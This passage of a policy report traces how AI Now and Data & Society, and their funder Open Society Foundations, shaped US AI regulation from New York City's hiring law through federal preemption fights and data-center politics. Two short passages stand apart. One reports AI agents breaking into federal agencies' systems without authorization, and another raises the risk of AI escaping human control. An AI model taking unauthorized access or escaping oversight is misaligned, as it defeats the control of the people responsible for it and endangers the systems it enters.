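The New York State Comptroller could examine the city's own enforcement, which the students could not. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the comptroller's December 2025 audit, which called enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025 "ineffective". City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases. The state auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached the right agency, so the low number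 of complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, though the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, still described enforcement gaps in August 2026. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took charge of the agency in early 2026 with a larger budget and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's agency could also revisit the three conditions that let employers exempt themselves, because its own rules set them.

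### Three advisers at the FTC

AI Now's most direct route into federal policy was through its staff. In November 2021 FTC chair Lina Khan appointed Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's faculty director, as senior adviser on artificial intelligence to the chair. Khan also appointed Amba Kak, AI Now's director of global policy, and Sarah Myers West, a research scholar there, as senior advisers on artificial intelligence. The FTC said they would join an informal AI Strategy Group and work with the agency's technologists and policy staff.

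Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) described the appointments as a likely sign of more attention to facial recognition. Kak had studied the regulation of biometric systems, and Alvaro Bedoya, then a nominee for the commission, was also an expert on the subject. As advisers, the three researchers had access to the commissioners but could not vote on cases or rules.

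Conservative critics accused donors of placing their own people inside regulators. The Daily Wire, a conservative news outlet, made this charge mainly against the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, so it is weak evidence about OSF. The most visible donor in the FTC's announcement was Minderoo, an Australian philanthropy whose name was on Whittaker's research chair at NYU. OSF's funding of AI Now is unconfirmed.

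Khan chose the advisers, and a regulator short of technical knowledge has good reason to hire academics who have it. Khan's other appointments that day were a law professor from Fordham and an economist from Northeastern. This answers the claim that a donor arranged the jobs. It is a weaker answer to the milder charge that foundations pay for years of research by people with a particular outlook and a sympathetic official later hires them. That can happen without any coordination, and conservative donors can support future officials in the same way. The fair test is whether the public can see who paid for the earlier work, and for OSF and AI Now it largely cannot.

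### Impact assessments in Washington

Congress had taken up impact assessments before the FTC appointments. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* explains that the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 would have required companies with many users to assess automated systems that affect sensitive areas of people's lives. Its author did most of the work on the paper as a program director at Data & Society. In 2022, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a revised bill that would have required companies to report summaries of their assessments to the FTC. Neither bill became law.

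It is unclear whether the framework that Reisman and colleagues published led to the first bill, which came a year later. The framework covered public agencies, while the bill covered companies, and its sponsors could have taken the idea of impact assessments from environmental or privacy law, which already used them. AI Now's influence on Local Law 144 is also hard to establish. The compliance researchers trace that law to New York's earlier struggles over algorithmic transparency, in which AI Now was one of many participants, and the case for crediting one of its funders is even weaker.

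The evidence is firmer for the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022 as voluntary guidance. The Blueprint set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Its notes on impact assessments cited *Assembling Accountability* and AI Now's 2018 framework, alongside other researchers' proposals, as examples of how to design one. The drafters therefore knew the two institutes' work and considered it worth recommending. Rashida Richardson, AI Now's former director of policy research, had also joined the White House office in 2021, and any advice she gave colleagues there would not appear in the citations.

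## From 2023 to December 2026, corporate power and a change of government

On November 1, 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, OSF and nine other foundations pledged to coordinate their funding so that AI would serve the public interest. Vice President Kamala Harris's office promoted the pledge that day, and the foundations took their five aims from needs that Harris had identified. Open Society Foundations lists them:

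- protecting democracy and people's rights and freedoms
- using AI to innovate in the public interest
- empowering workers as AI changes their industries
- making AI models, and the companies that build or use them, more transparent and accountable
- supporting international rules and norms for AI

The $200 million figure was the total that all ten foundations had invested in the field, with no breakdown by foundation. OSF did not commit a specific sum of new money in the announcement. Four months earlier, it had announced a reorganization that would cut at least 40 percent of its staff.

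The foundations also said they would support research on monopoly in the technology industry and new economic thinking about competition. AI Now had made those subjects central to its work that spring.

### The argument about concentrated power

In April 2023 Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now published *Confronting Tech Power*, the institute's 2023 Landscape report. It argues that a few firms have an advantage in building large AI systems because they hold vast amounts of data from their search engines, phones and social networks, and own most of the cloud computing that others must rent. The report also describes a geopolitical advantage, in which officials who see AI as a race with China come to treat the biggest US firms as national assets and hesitate to restrain them.

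These advantages reinforce each other. A start-up that wants to train a large model usually rents computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and may take investment from the same company. Much of that investment returns to the investor as cloud fees. If the model succeeds, the cloud company can sell it to its existing business customers, while an independent rival would have to win those customers one by one.

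The last step in the argument links market power to harm. A supplier that customers and governments cannot easily replace can set prices, resist outside testing and lobby against rules. *Artificial Power*, the 2025 Landscape report by Kate Brennan, Kak and West, stresses that most people do not choose the AI systems that affect them most. Employers, landlords and public agencies choose for them. A warehouse worker, for example, cannot switch away from the software that sets the pace of work.

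New York City's MyCity portal, a website for city services, shows how the argument applies to a single project. In 2024 the news site The Markup found that the portal's chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, had told businesses they could do things that were illegal. Testing could catch such errors, but correcting them would not solve the problem Brennan (2024) raised with the City Council that autumn in *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City’s Public AI Infrastructure Projects*. According to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Associate Director Kate Brennan Testifies* (2024), Brennan said that projects like MyCity let large technology firms use citizens' data to entrench their existing advantage.

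This is why AI Now came to prefer limiting companies over auditing their systems. An audit checks whether a system meets a standard, without questioning the system's existence or who owns it. In its 2023 report, AI Now objected that audits leave outsiders to prove harm, often with access that the company controls, and that large firms can shape the standards. New York City's later experience with its hiring law supports the objection.

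AI Now wanted bans on some uses of AI, limits on the data companies may collect, tougher merger control and a requirement that companies show a product is safe before releasing it. It set out a similar program in August 2023 in *Zero Trust AI Governance*, written with the advocacy groups Accountable Tech and EPIC. AI Now Institute's *AI Regulation* recommends binding conditions for public contracts, so that a government could reject or cancel a deal if the vendor could not meet them.

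Testing is still necessary under limits, however. A regulator that demands proof of safety needs some way to judge the proof, and a legislature that bans a use needs evidence that it is harmful. The two approaches differ in who has to produce the evidence and what happens if the results are poor. New York City's hiring law lets an employer publish a poor result and keep using the tool, while AI Now's approach would keep the product off the market.

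### Replies to the argument

Critics can point to competition from companies such as China's DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a model that rivaled leading US systems and let anyone download it. If newcomers can do this, a handful of US firms may not control AI. A federal judge accepted a related argument in September 2025. The judge had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

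West, Meredith Whittaker and the researcher David Gray Widder had answered part of this objection in 2023. They argued that a freely available model still needs chips and cloud services, so the companies that own these profit from it. Their argument is stronger for infrastructure than for models. A business that can choose among several free models has bargaining power over any company that sells one, even if it rents its computers from Microsoft.

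Others object that the rules would slow innovation. Legal fees that are trivial for Google can strain a company of ten people, so strict rules could strengthen the firms they target. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, but merger limits are harder to adjust. Many founders and investors hope to sell to a large firm, and if regulators block those sales, fewer people may finance start-ups. *Confronting Tech Power* is more persuasive about the harm large firms do than about the drawbacks of restraining them.

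The hardest objection to answer concerns catastrophic risk. An AI system that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon is dangerous however many companies can make it. More competition could increase the danger, because each company would have more reason to release its product before a rival does.

AI Now doubts the usual framing of this risk. In April 2025 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, told TechCrunch that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) was too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically", according to a press digest from the AI Now Institute. But AI Now does not dismiss severe harm. That month it also published Khlaaf's report on the national security risks of weak AI safety frameworks, which argued that AI companies' own standards fall short of those long used in fields such as nuclear power. An earlier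 paper by Khlaaf covered commercial AI in military use, and AI Now Institute's *Research Areas* now includes safety and security.

Khlaaf's demand for established engineering standards is reasonable, but the vagueness of "general intelligence" does not settle how dangerous a particular system is. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that by October 2026, AI agents had broken into several federal agencies' systems without authorization. The risk is clear without a definition of general intelligence. The incidents also support AI Now's complaint that companies test powerful products largely on their own terms, so the two camps have more reason to agree on outside oversight than their disputes suggest.

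### The executive order and its revocation

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and told federal agencies to manage the risks of their own AI systems. The White House budget office drafted rules for the agencies, and AI Now submitted comments that December. West testified to the Senate that month on algorithms and competition. Kak appeared at a Senate hearing in 2024 with a law professor, a Mozilla policy director and the head of an app developers' association, according to the U.S. Senate record.

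The budget office's final rules, issued in March 2024, required agencies to assess the impact of systems that could affect people's rights or safety. This was the closest the federal government had come to what AI Now proposed in 2018. AI Now submitted comments during the process, but this does not establish that it changed the text.

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. In April, his budget office replaced the agency rules based on the order but still required impact assessments for "high-impact" uses. The effect of this requirement depends on how candidly agencies assess systems they want to use.

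The groups lost much of their access to the executive branch and began to oppose its policy more openly. When the administration prepared an AI Action Plan in July 2025 that favored faster development, AI Now helped organize a rival "People's AI Action Plan". West argued that the public should have a say in whether and how AI is used, according to a press excerpt from the AI Now Institute.

### The fight over state laws

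New federal limits were unlikely, so state laws mattered more, and Congress considered overriding them through preemption. A preemptive federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

In May 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on the enforcement of state AI laws. Kak testified against it before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on May 21, according to the AI Now Institute. The House passed the ban the next day as part of a large budget bill. According to *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, a report by the liberal advocacy group Center for American Progress Action, the ban would also have stopped local governments from restricting AI data centers.

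The Senate's softer version of the ban would have required states to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive certain federal broadband money (Federation of American Scientists, 2025). In July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The result cannot be credited to AI Now, because Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had also opposed the ban. AI Now's documented part was one witness's testimony in the House, which voted for the ban.

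Republican leaders tried again that November, through the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. That attempt also failed. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Supporters of preemption make a serious argument that a company selling the same model in fifty states may face fifty sets of duties, some of them contradictory. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked for a temporary override of certain state laws while Congress wrote a national standard. But Congress might never write one. It had failed to pass either version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and companies that already had relief from state law would have little reason to press for new federal duties.

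The Great American AI Act, a draft bill of June 2026, was meant to address this concern by combining both parts. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* adds that large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, while states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models". Under that wording, a state law on how employers use hiring software would probably survive. State lawmakers read the draft more broadly, warning in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that it would freeze a sweeping set of state laws.

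AI Now signed a separate letter against the draft, published by Demand Progress as *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The signers conceded that the draft had worthwhile provisions, such as transparency from the largest developers, but said Congress could pass those separately. A copy from Check My Ads, a group that monitors online advertising, lists AI Now as a signer and includes a call for a strong federal floor. Data & Society joined unions and civil rights groups in a letter focused on workers, published by the Economic Policy Institute, that made a similar demand. The signatures show the two institutes' positions, but not how much either contributed to the letters or influenced how any member of Congress voted.

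### Cities and data centers

In October 2025 Alli Finn, AI Now's partnership and strategy lead, prepared testimony titled "Invest in People, Not in Corporate Power" for the Philadelphia City Council.

The New York City Council passed bills in November 2025 to create an AI oversight office. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the council's technology committee, promised enforceable standards in place of voluntary guidance (New York City Council, 2025). The city's 2019 task force, which included a member from AI Now, had not agreed on such powers. No source connects AI Now to the 2025 bills.

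The council returned to the subject on October 5, 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents. EPIC (2026), whose counsel testified, called it a rare council-wide hearing on a series of AI bills. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to send representatives, and former employees of AI companies were due to speak as whistleblowers. Aashna Agarwal, a program associate at AI Now, also testified. The hearing lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, so her appearance alone is weak evidence of influence on the bills.

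Critics of corporate power in AI could also target data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Data centers need land, water and large amounts of electricity, and a city council can refuse them a building permit even if it cannot regulate a model built in California. In December 2025 AI Now launched a report on using policy to stop data center expansion, and in September 2026 it advertised for a local policy researcher with expertise in land use.

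AI Now Institute's online guide recommends that local governments without the power to ban data centers write goals into the approval process and reject applications that do not meet them. In *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, the institute asks Congress to keep permits under state and local control and to prevent the president from using emergency powers to override zoning laws. In *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*, it argues that more data centers speed up the use of AI by employers and landlords, so communities need control over both.

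The link is plausible, but blocking data centers is an imprecise way to control AI. A town that rejects one protects its own land and power supply, but the developer may build elsewhere and sell the same hiring software to the town's employers. Local rejections would slow AI itself only if there were enough of them to make computing scarce. Scarcity would favor companies that already own data centers, which could worsen the concentration AI Now wants to reduce.

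Electricity bills have given the subject political weight. In March 2026 the White House published a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies are expected to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their data centers need, as the law firm Mintz (2026) explains. By late September, a measure on AI's electricity costs was the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

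On November 13, 2026, the AI Now Institute opposed a bill before Congress in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), calling the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. The institute also objected that the bill would take away some of the few powers that local, state and Tribal authorities have over technology companies, and would speed up data center construction in return for token protections for electricity customers. The statement is recent and has had no documented effect on the bill.

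AI Now said that voters had rejected the AI buildout in that month's elections. This claim has some support. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that put new restrictions on data centers, according to Catenacci (2026), in *Soros Groups Orchestrated China-Funded Scheme To Harass Seattle Data Center Developers*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. But such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, and a vote against a nearby data center is not necessarily a vote against AI.

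### Pressure on OSF

Catenacci focused on a class action filed that week against the Foundation to Promote Open Society, OSF's larger US grantmaking entity. The plaintiffs accuse the foundation of conspiring in a Chinese-backed scheme to obstruct data centers in Seattle. The lead plaintiff, a union electrician, claims to have lost hundreds of thousands of dollars in wages. No court has yet tested these allegations, and local concerns about noise, land use and electricity prices are an obvious explanation for opposition to data centers.

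The federal government began putting heavier pressure on OSF in 2025. That August, Trump called for racketeering charges against George Soros and his son Alex, who chairs OSF. The New York Times reported in September that a senior Justice Department official had since told several US attorneys' offices to plan investigations of the foundations. OSF called the accusations politically motivated and said that it condemns terrorism and does not fund it. Also in September, Trump signed a memorandum on domestic terrorism that directed agencies to examine the funding of political violence.

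The Internal Revenue Service has since opened at least four criminal investigations of left-wing organizations, according to an internal memo described in *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (Walker, 2026). The memo does not name them, so it is unknown whether OSF or any of its grantees is among the four. Even if it leads to no charges, an investigation costs money to answer and may make grantees wary of a donor.

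It is also unclear whether OSF still funds AI accountability in the United States. Its latest entry on Data & Society's list of funders covers 2024 to 2025, and the list ends with grants from 2024. There is no confirmed OSF grant to a US group in this field that began in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that OSF has withdrawn, because a private foundation can file its tax return as late as November of the following year, and returns for 2026 are not due until 2027. A reduction would be consistent with OSF's smaller staff and lower spending, but there is no evidence that political pressure caused one.

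### Humanity AI without OSF

Other foundations have meanwhile expanded their support. Humanity AI, a joint fund of ten foundations, plans to spend $500 million over five years. The ten founding partners named by Humanity AI (2026) include six foundations that joined OSF in the 2023 pledge, but not OSF itself.

| Membership | Foundations |
|---|---|
| 2023 pledge and Humanity AI | Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Packard |
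| 2023 pledge only | Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, OSF, Wallace Global Fund |
| Humanity AI only | Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon, Siegel |

Neither the fund nor OSF has publicly explained OSF's absence. It may reflect OSF's reorganization or a choice to fund groups directly. Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons and Wallace also stayed out.

On May 12, 2026, Humanity AI announced its first grants, worth $8 million. AI Now received $500,000 for policy research on accountability for AI's effects on labor, climate and government. Nine other organizations, including the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Council on Foreign Relations, each received the same amount, according to the Ford Foundation. The remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a program that Data & Society leads with the Digital Public Library of America. It will begin with meetings in libraries across the country about how communities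 can influence the way AI is built and used.

The AI Civics award equals about half of Data & Society's 2024 revenue, but the two partners' shares are not public. The award also takes the institute further into public education, a different task from the studies of drivers and impact assessments it became known for. In September Humanity AI invited applications for another $10 million, for community-led projects in education, labor and the economy, and the humanities and arts. The three areas do not include courts or policing, where much of the early work on algorithmic bias began.
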